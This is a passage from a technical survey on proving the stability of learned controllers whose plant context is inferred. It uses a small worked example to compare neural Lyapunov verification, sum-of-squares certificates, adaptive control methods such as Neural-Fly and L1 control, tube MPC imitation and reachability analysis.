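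Niloy and colleagues first tested the method on an inverted pendulum whose actuator delivers between 20% and 100% of the commanded torque. This fraction plays the same role as b in the small plant, and it can change by at most 0.1 per unit of time. The estimated region of attraction covers every angle of the pendulum. They then tested the method on a quadrotor with six state variables for position and velocity and three context variables for the components of an outside force.

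A proof allows no violations, but in both tests a search over a million adversarial samples found that about 1% violated the third condition by more than the tolerance of 0.001. The search steers samples towards violations, so 1% is not an estimate of the share of all states that violate the condition. V may still fall at the violating points, but more slowly than the condition requires.

The simulated trajectories gave better results. For each plant, all one million runs from the estimated region converged, as did another million from a wider region. However, each plant was tested under only one pattern of change in θ. The quadrotor's pattern was demanding, with rates up to about 7.5 times the limit used in training, but convergence under one pattern does not establish convergence under others. The two-matrix plant, for example, would pass a test in which the context alternated every five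 steps but fail one in which it alternated at every step.

Niloy and colleagues did not attempt a formal proof. They explain that current neural network verifiers do not directly support their level-set condition, which contains a nested maximum over θ. They approximated this maximum on a grid of 10 values of θ for the pendulum and 27 for the quadrotor. They argue that the grid is fine enough because V is Lipschitz in θ, meaning its rate of change with θ is bounded. But they do not give the bound, which is needed to calculate how much higher V might be between grid points.

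The nested condition may be the wrong one to prove anyway. In the two-matrix plant, the state (0, 1) has V₁ = 16 and V₂ = 1. One step in context 1 moves it to (2, 0.5), where V₁ = 8 and V₂ = 64.25. V₁ has halved, but the state has left the nested set, where both functions are at most 16. Showing that V decreases throughout the nested set therefore doesn't show that the state stays there. A proof should check the decrease wherever V(x, θ) ≤ ρ for the current θ, and use the nested set only to choose starting states. This condition contains no maximum, so existing verifiers could in principle handle it. They would still reject the trained networks because of the violations already found, unless requiring a slower decrease removed all of those violations.

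The result is therefore good evidence of stability, but not a proof. It also assumes that the controller can measure θ. For the quadrotor, Niloy and colleagues suggest estimating the force in practice, which would introduce an error that their conditions do not cover.

### Proving a condition for a whole box of states

Testing any finite number of points leaves the inputs between them unchecked. A bound-propagation verifier covers those inputs too, by computing a guaranteed bound on a function over a whole box of inputs, defined by a range for each variable. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies the leading tool of this kind, α,β-CROWN, to control.

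The simplest method calculates a range for each operation in turn. Take the schedule k(b) = 1.2/b for the small plant, with b from 0.2 to 4. To prove stability, the verifier has to show that the factor 1.2 − b k(b) lies between −1 and 1 for every b. The true factor is always zero. But k ranges from 0.3 to 6, so the method calculates a range of 0.06 to 24 for the product of b and k, and −22.8 to 1.14 for the factor. These ranges are too wide because the method treats b and k as independent. It includes the case where the gain meant for b = 0.2 acts on a plant with b = 4, which is the same mismatch that a badly wrong estimate of b would cause.

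Splitting the range of b reduces the problem. For b between 1.15 and 2.1, the same calculation puts the factor between −0.99 and 0.54, which proves stability for that piece. If the verifier keeps halving the pieces that fail, it proves stability over the whole range from 0.2 to 4 with seven pieces.

α,β-CROWN preserves more of the link between variables by using linear bounds. It places each nonlinear operation between two linear functions. For example, a ReLU unit outputs its input z if z is positive and zero otherwise. If z lies between −1 and 3, the output is never above 0.75(z + 1) and never below αz, for any α from 0 to 1. Working backwards from the output, the verifier combines these bounds into a single linear function of the inputs that never exceeds the function of interest. The minimum of a linear function over a box is at a corner, so it is easy to calculate. If this minimum is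 positive, the function is positive everywhere in the box.

If the minimum is not positive, the verifier splits the box in two and repeats the check on each half. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds, partly because more ReLU units have inputs that keep the same sign throughout the box, which makes those units exactly linear. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The run ends with a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer.

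Lyapunov conditions need some rewriting because the region of attraction is usually not a box. Requiring V to fall throughout a surrounding box often fails even when the controller is stable in the region of interest. For a plant in discrete time, Li and colleagues instead check that every x in the box satisfies at least one of these conditions:

- V falls by at least a fraction κ in the next step, and the next state is also in the box;
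- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x is outside the region that the proof is about.

If this holds, and V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, every trajectory that starts in the box with V below ρ stays in that region and converges to the target.

Li and colleagues also extend the method to disturbances by adding a dimension to the box for each disturbance variable. A known context θ can be added in the same way. If V depends only on x, the proof covers arbitrary changes of context. If V also depends on θ, a discrete-time proof must consider both the current and the next value of θ, which adds two dimensions for each context variable. In continuous time, one dimension per context variable is enough, but the verifier must also check the extreme rates of change of θ.

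Each added dimension can multiply the number of boxes. If every context variable had to be split into seven pieces, as b was, three variables would multiply the number of boxes by 343, and the eight in Rapid Motor Adaptation's context vector would multiply it by nearly six million. The verifier can often use fewer boxes by splitting only those that fail, along the dimension to which the bound is most sensitive, but the number can still grow exponentially with the number of variables.

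### Sum-of-squares certificates

Sum-of-squares methods prove an inequality by algebra. If a polynomial can be written as a sum of squares, it is never negative. To prove an inequality on a limited range, one can add terms that are nonnegative on that range. With u = −0.5 x, for example, the small plant satisfies

1 − (1.2 − 0.5b)² = 0.25 (b − 0.44)(4 − b) + 0.09 b.

The left side is the fraction by which x² falls in one step. For b between 0.44 and 4, both terms on the right are nonnegative and the last is at least 0.0396, so x² falls by at least 3.96% per step. Anyone can check this proof by multiplying out the brackets. Sum-of-squares programs search for such identities automatically, without dividing the range into boxes.

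The method needs polynomials, and the calculation grows quickly with the number of variables and the degree. To keep the search manageable, designers also restrict V. In the sum-of-squares method that Niloy and colleagues used as a comparison for the pendulum, the matrix that defines V could not depend on the pendulum's angular speed. The resulting region of attraction was much smaller than the one from their neural networks. The larger region is not necessarily better, though, because it had only passed tests, while the sum-of-squares method is designed to produce proofs.

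### Invariant sets and contraction

Some safety claims require only that the state never leave a certain set. A set is forward-invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it. If the set contains no unsafe states, those trajectories are safe even if the state never settles. With u = −0.5x and b between 0.44 and 4, the interval from −1 to 1 is forward-invariant because one step maps it into the interval from −0.98 to 0.98 for any b in that range.

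A verifier such as α,β-CROWN can check whether a box is invariant, meaning that the controller keeps every state that starts in the box inside it, but the box must have the right shape. In context 1 of the two-matrix plant, the square with both state variables between −1 and 1 is not invariant, because the corner (1, 1) moves to (2.5, 0.5). Narrowing the second variable's range to between −0.25 and 0.25 makes the box invariant. Context 2 needs a box that is narrow in the first variable instead, and no bounded set around the target is invariant under both contexts.

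Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, find a suitable shape by training an invertible neural network to change the coordinates of the state until a fixed box appears to be invariant in the new coordinates. They then use α,β-CROWN to try to prove that it is. If the proof succeeds, the network's inverse turns the box into a curved invariant set in the original coordinates. They report success on all 45 test systems, while a method they adapted from a related problem found no invariant set for any of them. They also describe an earlier test, by Harapanahalli and colleagues, that can prove that a given parallelotope (a slanted box) is invariant but does not specify how to find another candidate if the proof fails.

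This approach suits a verifier who has to judge a finished controller made by someone else. Methods that train the controller and V together are of little use here, because they change the controller until a proof works. But Song and colleagues' proof does not include a varying context. To add one, the verifier would have to show that the set maps into itself for every permitted θ.

A contraction proof shows that any two trajectories in a region approach each other, with distance measured by a function that can vary with the state. The effect of the starting state therefore fades over time. This is useful when the target moves with the context, because the proof does not need a fixed target. Li and colleagues turn the condition into an inequality about a state x and a nearby state x + δ, which α,β-CROWN can check once an invariant region is available. The box of inputs to verify must cover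 both x and δ, so it has twice as many dimensions as the state.

### How large a system has been proved stable

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed figures in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*. They trained controllers and Lyapunov functions for continuous-time plants and tried to verify them with α,β-CROWN.

| Plant | State variables | What was proved | Verification time |
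|---|---|---|---|
| Four small benchmarks, such as a pendulum | 2 | Region of attraction | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Cart that balances a pole | 4 | Region of attraction | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor moving in a vertical plane | 6 | One forward-invariant set | 58 hours |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | Nothing | None |

For the largest plant, more than a million sampled trajectories all converged, but a longer search could often still find violations of the Lyapunov condition. An older solver, dReal, took between two minutes and eleven hours on the two-variable plants and gave no answer for the cart. The proofs of a region of attraction also leave out a small set around the target. The trained V is not guaranteed to be zero at the target, so some violations of the Lyapunov condition close to it are unavoidable. The proofs show that the state enters this set and stays there, which is enough for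 most purposes but weaker than convergence to the target.

Stability is somewhat easier to prove in discrete time, because the verifier does not have to bound the derivative of V. In their 2026 tutorial, Li and colleagues report that including the verifier's bounds in training produced a planar quadrotor controller that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. This suggests that a full stability proof in discrete time is feasible for systems with six state variables.

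Other methods have also been limited to small systems. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) used mixed-integer programming, which can represent ReLU networks exactly by assigning a binary variable to each unit that could be either active or inactive. It verified controllers with 177 trainable parameters for a pendulum and a path-following vehicle, each with two state variables, and left larger plants to future work.

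The context is fixed in all these benchmarks, and letting it vary would add dimensions to the verification problem. The cart-pole has four state variables, so varying the pole's length would make it a five-dimensional problem. The quadrotor of Niloy and colleagues has nine dimensions, six for the state and three for the force. The policy in Rapid Motor Adaptation has 50 inputs, so proving its stability directly would be a far larger problem than any in the table, even if the policy were given the true context.

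## Accounting for error in the inferred context

To extend a proof that assumes the context is known to a policy that acts on an estimate, a verifier has to bound the estimation error and show that the control loop tolerates errors of that size. An error bound usually assumes informative data, but the data depend on the policy's actions, which depend on the estimate. If the error bound assumes that the loop is stable and the stability proof assumes that the error is small, the argument is circular.

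The small plant shows the difficulty once it has a disturbance w:

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + b u(t) + w(t), with |w(t)| ≤ 0.01.

### How much error the loop tolerates

Under u = −(1.2/b̂) x, each step multiplies the state by 1.2 (1 − b/b̂). This factor lies between −1 and 1 when b/b̂ is between 0.167 and 1.833, so for b = 1, any estimate from about 0.55 to 6 makes the state shrink. An estimate of five times the true value is safe, though the state then shrinks by only 4% per step. An estimate of half the true value makes the state grow in magnitude by 20% per step, because the controller overcorrects.

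With a disturbance, the state cannot settle at exactly zero, so the property to prove is input-to-state stability. It means that the effect of the starting state fades and that the state ends up within a distance of the target that depends only on the size of the disturbance. If |1 − b/b̂| never exceeds some e below 0.833, the small plant satisfies

|x(t)| ≤ (1.2e)ᵗ |x(0)| + 0.01/(1 − 1.2e).

With an exact estimate, the state stays within 0.01 of zero from the first step. With e = 0.5 it ends up within 0.025, and with e = 0.8 within 0.25.

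For a general policy, suppose an estimation error of size ε changes the action by at most Lε. The loop with the estimated context then behaves like the loop with the true context plus an actuator disturbance of size up to Lε. If the loop with the true context is input-to-state stable, the state converges to a neighbourhood of the target whose size depends on Lε. A Lyapunov function from the previous section can often supply the constants, provided it decreases fast enough to leave some margin. Since ε rarely goes to zero, convergence to a neighbourhood is often the most we can prove.

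### Quiet data and bad estimates

With a disturbance w, the one-step estimate b̂ = (x(t+1) − 1.2 x(t)) / u(t) equals b + w/u, so its error can be as large as 0.01/|u|. For b = 1 and u = 0.02, the estimate may be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, and b/b̂ can reach 2, which is outside the stable range. To keep b/b̂ below 1.833, |u| has to exceed 0.022/b, which is 0.022 for b = 1 and 0.11 for b = 0.2. A weak actuator therefore needs a larger input before its strength can be estimated safely.

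Control engineers call an input exciting if it reveals the unknown parameters, and persistently exciting if it keeps doing so. A good controller tends to remove excitation because it brings x close to zero, which makes u = −(1.2/b̂) x small too. For example, suppose that b and its estimate b̂ are both 1 and x = 0.01. The controller applies u = −0.012, a disturbance of 0.01 arrives, and x is again 0.01. The controller now computes b̂ = 0.17 and raises it to 0.2, the lowest value in the known range. It then applies u = −0.06, a disturbance of −0.01 arrives, and x jumps to −0.058. The larger input gives a more accurate estimate, 1.17, and the state returns to about −0.01. Engineers call such episodes bursting.

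One can still prove a limit on the bursts. Suppose b = 1 and the controller recomputes b̂ at every step, keeping it between 0.2 and 4.

- If the last input was at least 0.03 in size, the error in b̂ is at most 1/3, b/b̂ lies between 0.75 and 1.5, and the next step multiplies |x| by at most 0.6 before the disturbance.
- If the last input was smaller than 0.03, b̂ may be anywhere from 0.2 to 4, but x cannot be large. The control law makes 1.2|x| equal to b̂|u|, so the step with the small input leaves |x| at no more than 3 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.1. The next step multiplies it by at most 4.8, which leaves |x| at no more than 0.49.

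From any starting state, |x| therefore falls to 0.49 or less and stays there. This bound is 49 times the limit for a controller that knows b, although it is loose because a single disturbance cannot cause the worst state and the worst estimate together.

Designers can reduce the problem in several ways. If the controller updates b̂ only after inputs of at least 0.03, the state settles within 0.025 after one such update for b = 1. But the controller may not detect a change in b until the state has grown. Adding a probing signal keeps the data informative but disturbs the plant. To keep |u| at 0.11 or more at all times, as b = 0.2 requires, the probe must push the state by up to 0.44 when b = 4.

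Averaging the estimates reduces the error if the disturbances are random. With independent disturbances uniformly distributed between −0.01 and 0.01, averaging 50 one-step estimates at |u| = 0.02 reduces the typical error to about 0.04. Averaging does not tighten the error bound in a worst-case proof, because a disturbance that always has the same sign as the input can shift every estimate by the same amount.

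Averaging also slows the response to a change of context. Suppose there is no noise, the controller averages the last 50 one-step estimates, and b jumps from 1 to 2. The state then grows by 67% over five steps before it begins to shrink. If b jumps from 1 to 4, the state grows for twenty steps, by a factor of more than 300,000. A claim about this controller therefore has to assume a limit on the size of the jumps as well as their frequency.

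Some contexts are not identifiable, meaning that the controller cannot tell them apart however much data it collects. If b is a motor's strength divided by its load, the controller can infer b from the motion but not the strength and load separately. This is harmless here because the controller only needs b. Feedback can also hide differences that matter. Suppose that the growth factor 1.2 is unknown as well. Under u = −x, a plant with growth factor 1.2 and b = 1 behaves exactly like one with growth factor 4.2 and b = 4, since both multiply the state by 0.2. Under u = −0.5x, the plant with b = 1 still converges, but the state of the plant with b = 4 more than doubles at each step. To tell the two apart, the controller has to vary its input in a way that is not a fixed multiple of x.

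### Why a small training loss is not an error bound

Even a mean squared training loss of 0.01 for b̂ allows an error of 0.5 in 4% of the training histories. If b = 1, underestimating it by that much destabilizes the loop. The loss also doesn't account for how the safe error varies with b. Underestimating b is safe by up to about 1.8 when b = 4, but only by up to 0.09 when b = 0.2, so an encoder can have a low average loss and still fail with weak actuators.

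The training histories may also differ from those in deployment. After a bad estimate, the policy takes an unusual action. This gives the encoder an unusual history, which may make its next estimate worse. Rapid Motor Adaptation's training data include the results of such mistakes, but only the mistakes made during training.

The error is harder to interpret for a latent vector such as ẑ, which has no physical units. If one doubles every number in both ẑ and z and halves the policy weights that multiply them, the robot behaves the same, but the error ‖ẑ − z‖ doubles. The error is therefore meaningful only together with the policy's sensitivity to ẑ. In Rapid Motor Adaptation, a verifier would have to bound that sensitivity over all relevant states and bound ‖ẑ − z‖ over every history that each context can produce. Each history contains 2,100 numbers, and which histories are possible depends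 on the policy.

A related attempt shows how such a proof can fall short. *From Points to Sets* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated quadrotor carrying a suspended load through a gate. The encoder compresses the 16 state variables, rather than a hidden context, into eight numbers. Instead of encoding a single measured state, the method encodes a set of states consistent with the measurement error and calculates a set that is sure to contain all the resulting codes. A safety filter then requires its condition to hold for that entire set. The quadrotor avoided hitting the gate in all five test flights with this filter, but in only one of five with a filter that used just the measured state.

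Bounding the codes was therefore feasible, but the proof also needs a model of how they change over time. Wu and colleagues used a linear model, whose largest error over 547 validation steps was 2.46. Subtracting the effect of this error made the safety margins for all three constraints negative, between −0.67 and −2.33, so they report that formal safety transfer is not yet achieved. Even positive margins would not have completed the proof, because the error could be larger outside the validation steps.

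### What information measures certify

Another approach is to measure how much information about the context the encoder preserves. *Observations Meet Actions* (Gu, Cao et al., 2025) uses mutual information I(A; B), the reduction in uncertainty about A from learning B. Let C be the context, O the first k steps of the trajectory and Z the encoder's output. An encoder is observation sufficient if I(C; Z) = I(C; O), meaning that Z keeps all the information O contains about C. It is weakly control sufficient if some policy using Z achieves the same expected return as the best policy that knows C. It is strongly control sufficient if Z also gives the correct value of every action in every context.

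Gu and colleagues then define the information residual as

I(C; τ) − I(C; Z) = [I(C; τ) − I(C; O)] + [I(C; O) − I(C; Z)].

The first bracket is the information lost by looking at only k steps, and the second is the information the encoder discards. They call the residual a "tight certificate" and state that it is zero exactly when the best policy using Z earns as much as the best policy that knows the context.

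As stated, this equivalence is too strong. One of their examples has two equally likely contexts and two actions, with a reward of 1 for the right action and −1 for the wrong one. An observation indicates the correct context with probability p. If p = 0.9, an encoder that preserves everything in the observation has zero residual, but the best policy using it receives an average reward of 0.8, compared with 1 for a policy that knows the context. The residual does not capture this gap because it measures only the information the encoder loses from the observation, and the observation itself does not fully determine the context. Their result on strong control sufficiency avoids this problem by assuming that the first k steps identify the context without error.

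When identification is only nearly perfect, Gu and colleagues bound the first bracket using the error rate δ of the best possible guess of the context and the number N of contexts:

I(C; τ) − I(C; O) ≤ h(δ) + δ log(N − 1), where h(δ) = −δ log δ − (1 − δ) log(1 − δ).

With 20 equally likely contexts, an error rate of 1% loses at most 0.12 of the 4.3 bits needed to identify the context. This bound is useful for checking whether the window is long enough, but it doesn't show which histories make up the 1% or what the controller does when the guess is wrong. In their model, the policy also has its code from the first step, so the model leaves out the period before identification.

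The small plant shows that stability depends only loosely on how much information the encoder keeps about b. Without noise, a single bit can stabilize every constant b from 0.2 to 4. The controller uses u = −1.5x if b is below 0.9 and u = −0.4x otherwise, which keeps the multiplier between −0.4 and 0.9. An encoder that sends only this bit discards most of the information about b, so its residual is large. Conversely, an encoder could preserve nearly all the information on average but, in rare cases, mistake b = 4 for b = 0.2. The controller would then apply u = −1.5x, and the state would grow by a factor of 4.8 per step. A small residual is therefore evidence of a good average return, which is what the theory concerns, but not of stability in every context.

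### Learned features with a provable update law

The methods of adaptive control can give a stronger result by letting the network do less. The network learns a set of features before or between runs, and a formula designed for the proof updates a few coefficients during the run. Shi, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Adaptive Nonlinear Control*, present a method of this kind, Online Meta-Adaptive Control. The plant is

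x(t+1) = f₀(x) + B(x) u − f(x, c) + w,

where f₀ and B are known, f is an unknown effect that depends on the context c, and ‖w‖ is at most W. The controller predicts f and chooses u to cancel it.

The main assumption is that the known part f₀, which usually includes a stabilizing feedback controller, is exponentially input-to-state stable. If an extra input v acts on it, the state satisfies

‖x(t)‖ ≤ β ρᵗ⁻¹ ‖x(1)‖ + γ Σ ρᵗ⁻¹⁻ᵏ ‖v(k)‖,

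with the sum running over k from 1 to t − 1 and ρ below 1, so old inputs matter less and less. Here v is whatever remains of f and w after the attempted cancellation. From this, Shi and colleagues show that the average size of the state is at most γ/(1 − ρ) times the root mean square of v, if each run starts at x = 0. In this case a mean squared error does lead to a guarantee, because it covers the run itself and not a training set. The guarantee also concerns an average. In a run of 10,000 steps, one excursion to a state of size 10 adds only 0.001 to it.

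The method has two levels of learning. The coefficients for the current context change at every step, while the features shared by all contexts change only between environments. If the prediction error is a convex function of both, then after N environments of T steps each,

average ‖x‖ ≤ γ/(1 − ρ) · √(W² + terms that shrink as N and T grow).

With online gradient descent, the extra terms shrink in proportion to 1/√N and 1/√T. As N and T grow, the bound approaches the one for a controller that knows f exactly. The bound for an ordinary adaptive controller that relearns all its parameters at every step improves with T but not with N.

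These results require actuators that can push the state in every direction, or at least in every direction in which the unknown effect acts. The true parameters must also lie in a known bounded set. If the model multiplies the shared parameters by the context's coefficients, neither can be identified uniquely, because doubling one and halving the other gives the same prediction. For this case, Shi and colleagues therefore assume that the controller can observe the true context after each environment, such as the wind speed after a flight. When a deep network supplies the features, the error is no longer convex in the network's weights, so the convex bounds do not apply. Shi and colleagues tested this version in experiments.

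O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, keep the deep network fixed during flight. They approximate the aerodynamic force on a drone as φ(q, q̇) a, where q is the drone's position, φ is a network and a is a vector of coefficients that depends on the wind. Training φ took 12 minutes of flight data in six constant wind conditions. In flight, the controller subtracts the predicted force φâ from its command and updates â by

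dâ/dt = −λâ − Pφᵀ R⁻¹ (φâ − y) + Pφᵀ s.

The first term pulls the coefficients towards zero. The second corrects the difference between the predicted force and the measured force y, as a Kalman filter would. R reflects the expected noise, and P sets the size of the correction. The third term responds to s, a combination of position and velocity errors.

The third term deals with the interaction between estimator and controller. An error in â produces a force error, which makes s larger. The usual Lyapunov function for such a law adds a measure of s to a measure of the coefficient error. In its derivative, the harm that the coefficient error does to s cancels against the correction that s makes to the coefficients. O'Connell and colleagues warn that simply joining an estimator like this to a controller can make the loop unstable without extra care. Their theorem states that the position error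 converges exponentially to a ball of radius at most

sup [C₁‖d‖ + C₂‖ε‖ + C₃(λ‖a‖ + ‖da/dt‖)],

where sup denotes the largest value over time. Here d is the part of the force that φ cannot represent, ε is the measurement noise and da/dt is the rate at which the true coefficients change with the wind. A change of context therefore appears directly in the bound, as does the price of pulling the coefficients towards zero.

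The theorem does not require persistent excitation, because good tracking only needs the predicted force φâ to be right for the movements the drone makes, even if some coefficients are wrong. The unknown force is also easier to measure than the unknown b in the small plant. If b is known and the plant has an unknown push d, then d = x(t+1) − 1.2x(t) − bu(t), which the controller can calculate even when u is zero. It can only estimate an unknown b when u is not zero. Online Meta-Adaptive Control and Neural-Fly both assume that the effect of the actuators is known, so neither result covers the small plant or a weakened motor.

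O'Connell and colleagues trained Neural-Fly in winds of up to 6.1 m/s and tested it in winds of up to 12.1 m/s. At 12.1 m/s, its mean position error was 8.7 cm, compared with 21.6 cm for a nonlinear controller whose only adaptation was an integral term. Neural-Fly's error was 5.3 cm in a constant wind of 8.5 m/s and 6.9 cm in wind that varied around that speed, an increase consistent with the da/dt term. But these errors can't be calculated from the theorem without knowing the constants and the size of d, and the theorem doesn't bound d in winds outside the training data. The proof also assumes that the force acting on the drone is the commanded force, whereas the real drone has delays and limited thrust.

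### Adding an adaptive controller to a trained policy

L1 adaptive control can add adaptation to a policy that someone has already trained. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control*, train a policy for the nominal plant dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. The real plant may differ from it:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x) Λ u + d(t, x),

where Λ is an unknown actuator gain and d covers other changes, including disturbances. The added controller predicts the state with the nominal model. It attributes the prediction error to a single combined disturbance σ, and adds an input that cancels its estimate of σ. A low-pass filter removes rapid changes from this input. The policy then acts on a plant that behaves much like the one it trained on, so it does not need to infer the context at all.

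Cheng and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the estimate of σ. Before the first update, after a sampling time T, the bound is simply the largest value that σ could have. From then on, the error is at most a quantity γ(T) that goes to zero as T does. Unlike the average loss of a trained encoder, this bound holds at every moment. It assumes that:

- the state and the input stay in known bounded sets;
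- the functions in the model change at limited rates;
- the sign of each actuator's effect is known, and each actuator mainly affects its own channel;
- the controller measures the state without noise.

The first assumption raises the consistency problem from the start of this section. The bound holds as long as the state stays in the set, but a stability proof has to show that the state stays there. *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control*, an earlier paper from 2021, says that guarantees for the whole loop exist under stronger assumptions, such as a known actuator gain, and leaves guarantees for its own more general setting to future work.

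The noise assumption limits how far one can reduce T. The update multiplies the prediction error by a/(eᵃᵀ − 1), where a is a design constant. With the values used for a simulated cart-pole, a = 10 and T = 0.002 seconds, this factor is about 500, so a measurement error of 0.001 would change the estimate of σ by about 0.5. The filter removes some of this error but also delays the correction.

L1 control can cancel only matched disturbances, those that act through the same channels as the actuators. Cheng and colleagues tested it on a real two-link pendulum with a motor on only one link. When they halved the actuator gain, a standard policy failed alone but succeeded with the L1 controller. When they also added 450 g to the second link, which causes an unmatched disturbance, the standard policy failed even with the L1 controller. A policy trained with domain randomization also failed alone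 in this test, but succeeded with the L1 controller. This suggests using domain randomization to handle disturbances the actuators cannot cancel and L1 control to handle the rest.

In an abstract for a 2026 talk, *Ontological robustness for certification of autonomous systems*, Hovakimyan reports that L1 controllers have distributional robustness guarantees, which a probabilistic planner could use. She offers these guarantees as a foundation for certificates, but the abstract contains no bounds.

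### Passing an interval to a robust controller

If an estimate comes with an error bound, the controller can use the whole interval of possible contexts instead of a single value. Suppose the small plant has just received u = 0.02 and the one-step estimate of b is 0.5. The true b is between 0 and 1, and the known range narrows this to between 0.2 and 1. A controller that relied on the estimate alone would use u = −2.4x, which is unstable if b = 1. A robust controller for the interval could use u = −1.5x, which is stable for every b in it.

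This idea leads to a complete proof that the controller stabilizes the small plant for every constant b from 0.2 to 4, given one small probing input. After an input of size 0.02 or more, the interval has a width of at most 1 and starts at 0.2 or higher, so its upper end is at most six times its lower end. A fixed gain can handle any ratio below 11. If the controller uses the midpoint of the interval as b̂, the multiplier stays between −0.86 and 0.86, and |x| settles at 0.07 or less. Because b is constant, the controller can keep the overlap of all the intervals so far, so the interval never widens and bursting cannot occur. If b can drift, the controller must widen the interval at each step by the largest possible change, and it needs fresh excitation from time to time.

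*Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to steering a car. A network estimates the tyres' cornering stiffness, which depends on the road's friction, from a camera image that an attacker may have altered. The method adds random noise to the image many times and uses the median of the network's estimates. If the attacker's change is no larger than ε and the noise has standard deviation v, the median for the altered image must lie between two percentiles of the estimates for the original image. With ε = v, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. An L1 adaptive controller then receives an interval wide enough to contain both the true stiffness and the estimate.

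The theorem assumes that the error on an unaltered image is at most β. The certificate therefore covers the attack but not the network's ordinary error, which is the main concern with an inferred context and must be bounded separately. Yang and colleagues also state that the result holds for alterations of any size, since larger ones only widen the interval. This relies on their definition of a robust control algorithm as one that returns a robust controller for any interval. But a wide enough interval may have no such controller, as with fixed gains on the small plant. *Constructive Learning for Agile Underactuated Control* (Jimenez Rodriguez, 2026), a thesis on walking and hopping robots, also describes structured controllers whose guarantees depend on learned quantities such as uncertainty estimates.

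### Imitating a robust tube controller

A network can also learn by imitating a controller that already has a guarantee. Tube model predictive control plans a path for a linear model without disturbances. A second feedback controller then keeps the real state within a tube around that path. If A_K is the matrix of the closed loop, 𝕎 the set of possible disturbances and ℤ the cross-section of the tube, the condition is

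A_K ℤ ⊕ 𝕎 ⊆ ℤ,

where ⊕ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other. A state in the tube therefore stays in it whatever the disturbance. The planner leaves enough room around the path that the whole tube respects the limits on states and inputs. On the small plant with a known b and a multiplier of 0.2, the tube extends 0.01/(1 − 0.2) = 0.0125 on either side of the path.

*Efficient Deep Learning of Robust, Adaptive Policies using Tube MPC-Guided Data Augmentation* (Zhao, Tagliabue and How, 2023) trains a drone policy to imitate a tube model predictive controller. In simulation, the controller receives the true conditions, while the policy receives a latent vector z, which an adaptation module estimates in flight, as in Rapid Motor Adaptation. The tube also provides extra training data, pairing states the drone may reach under disturbances with actions that keep it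 in the tube.

The policy would inherit the guarantee if its action never differed from the tube controller's by more than a known amount η. One could then treat the difference as a further disturbance. On the small plant, the tube would extend (0.01 + bη)/0.8 on either side. For b = 4 and η = 0.01, this is 0.0625, five times as far as before, and the planner would have to leave room for the wider tube. The bound η has to cover both the policy's imitation error and the effect of errors in ẑ, in every state the drone can reach.

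Zhao and colleagues choose 𝕎 to allow for errors from learning and estimation, but training only makes these errors small on average. The tube is also approximate, because they linearize the drone's model around hovering flight and estimate the tube by simulating random disturbances and drawing a box around the resulting deviations. Random disturbances rarely combine to produce the largest possible deviation. On the small plant with a multiplier of 0.8, for example, the state can deviate by up to 0.05, but the typical deviation under random disturbances is only about 0.01, so a simulation may never come near the limit.

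The evidence for the policy's robustness is therefore experimental. In simulation, the policy kept the average position error to 6.1 cm in wind 36% stronger than any in training, which exerted a force equal to about half the drone's weight. Certifying this robustness would require a proven bound on η and a tube guaranteed to contain every deviation.

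## Verifying the policy together with its memory

A verifier can treat the plant, the encoder and the policy as one system whose state includes everything the controller stores. This stored information is the last 50 observations and actions for a policy with a history window, or the hidden state for a recurrent network, meaning the numbers it carries from one step to the next. A proof about this joint state derives each estimate from the history behind it, so it needs no separate bound on the estimation error. The size of the joint state makes such a proof difficult.

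### Reachable sets with an unknown context

Reachability analysis starts from a set of states, computes a set guaranteed to contain every possible next state, and repeats the calculation from that new set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, every run from the starting set is safe for the number of steps computed. The computed sets are usually larger than the true ones, so an overlap with the unsafe states may be a false alarm.

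Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, trained a simple policy to steer a simulated vehicle past two obstacles. All the sampled runs avoided the obstacles, but the computed sets overlapped one of them, so the computation did not prove that the policy would avoid both. They then trained neural policies with a penalty on the size of the computed sets, which let them prove that a quadrotor with six state variables would avoid obstacles over 20 steps of 0.4 seconds. The policies had no memory, and the method does not help a verifier who receives a finished policy.

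An unknown context becomes an extra coordinate that starts anywhere in its range and stays constant. On the small plant without noise, for example, the adaptive controller u = −(1.2/b̂) x starts from b̂ = 4 and recomputes b̂ after each step. As shown earlier, if b is constant and x(0) is between −1 and 1, x(1) lies within ±1.14 and x is zero from step two onwards.

If the verifier instead lets b take any value in the range at each step, the analysis includes a run with b = 0.2 in the first step and b = 4 in the second. The controller infers b̂ = 0.2 and applies the corresponding gain to a plant with b = 4, so |x(2)| can reach 26. This is a false alarm if the claim assumes constant b, since no such plant exists, but it is correct if the claim allows b to jump at every step. If b can drift, the verifier adds a bounded change to the extra coordinate at each step.

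If the computed sets are boxes, keeping b constant is not enough, because a box loses the link between b̂ and b. The bound on |x(2)| is again 26, as in the interval calculation for the gain schedule. Splitting the range of b into six pieces, each with an upper end 1.65 times its lower end, works here too. Within a piece, the multiplier 1.2 (1 − b/b̂) lies between −0.78 and 0.47. The bound on |x| therefore falls by at least 22% per step after the first, which is enough to prove that x stays within ±2 and is within ±0.1 at step 50.

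This calculation relies on substituting the plant equation into b̂ = (x(t+1) − 1.2 x(t)) / u(t), which shows that b̂ equals b. A program that handled x(t+1), x(t) and u(t) as three separate ranges would have to divide by a range containing zero and would get no bound. A trained encoder doesn't allow this substitution, so the program itself has to preserve the link between history and context.

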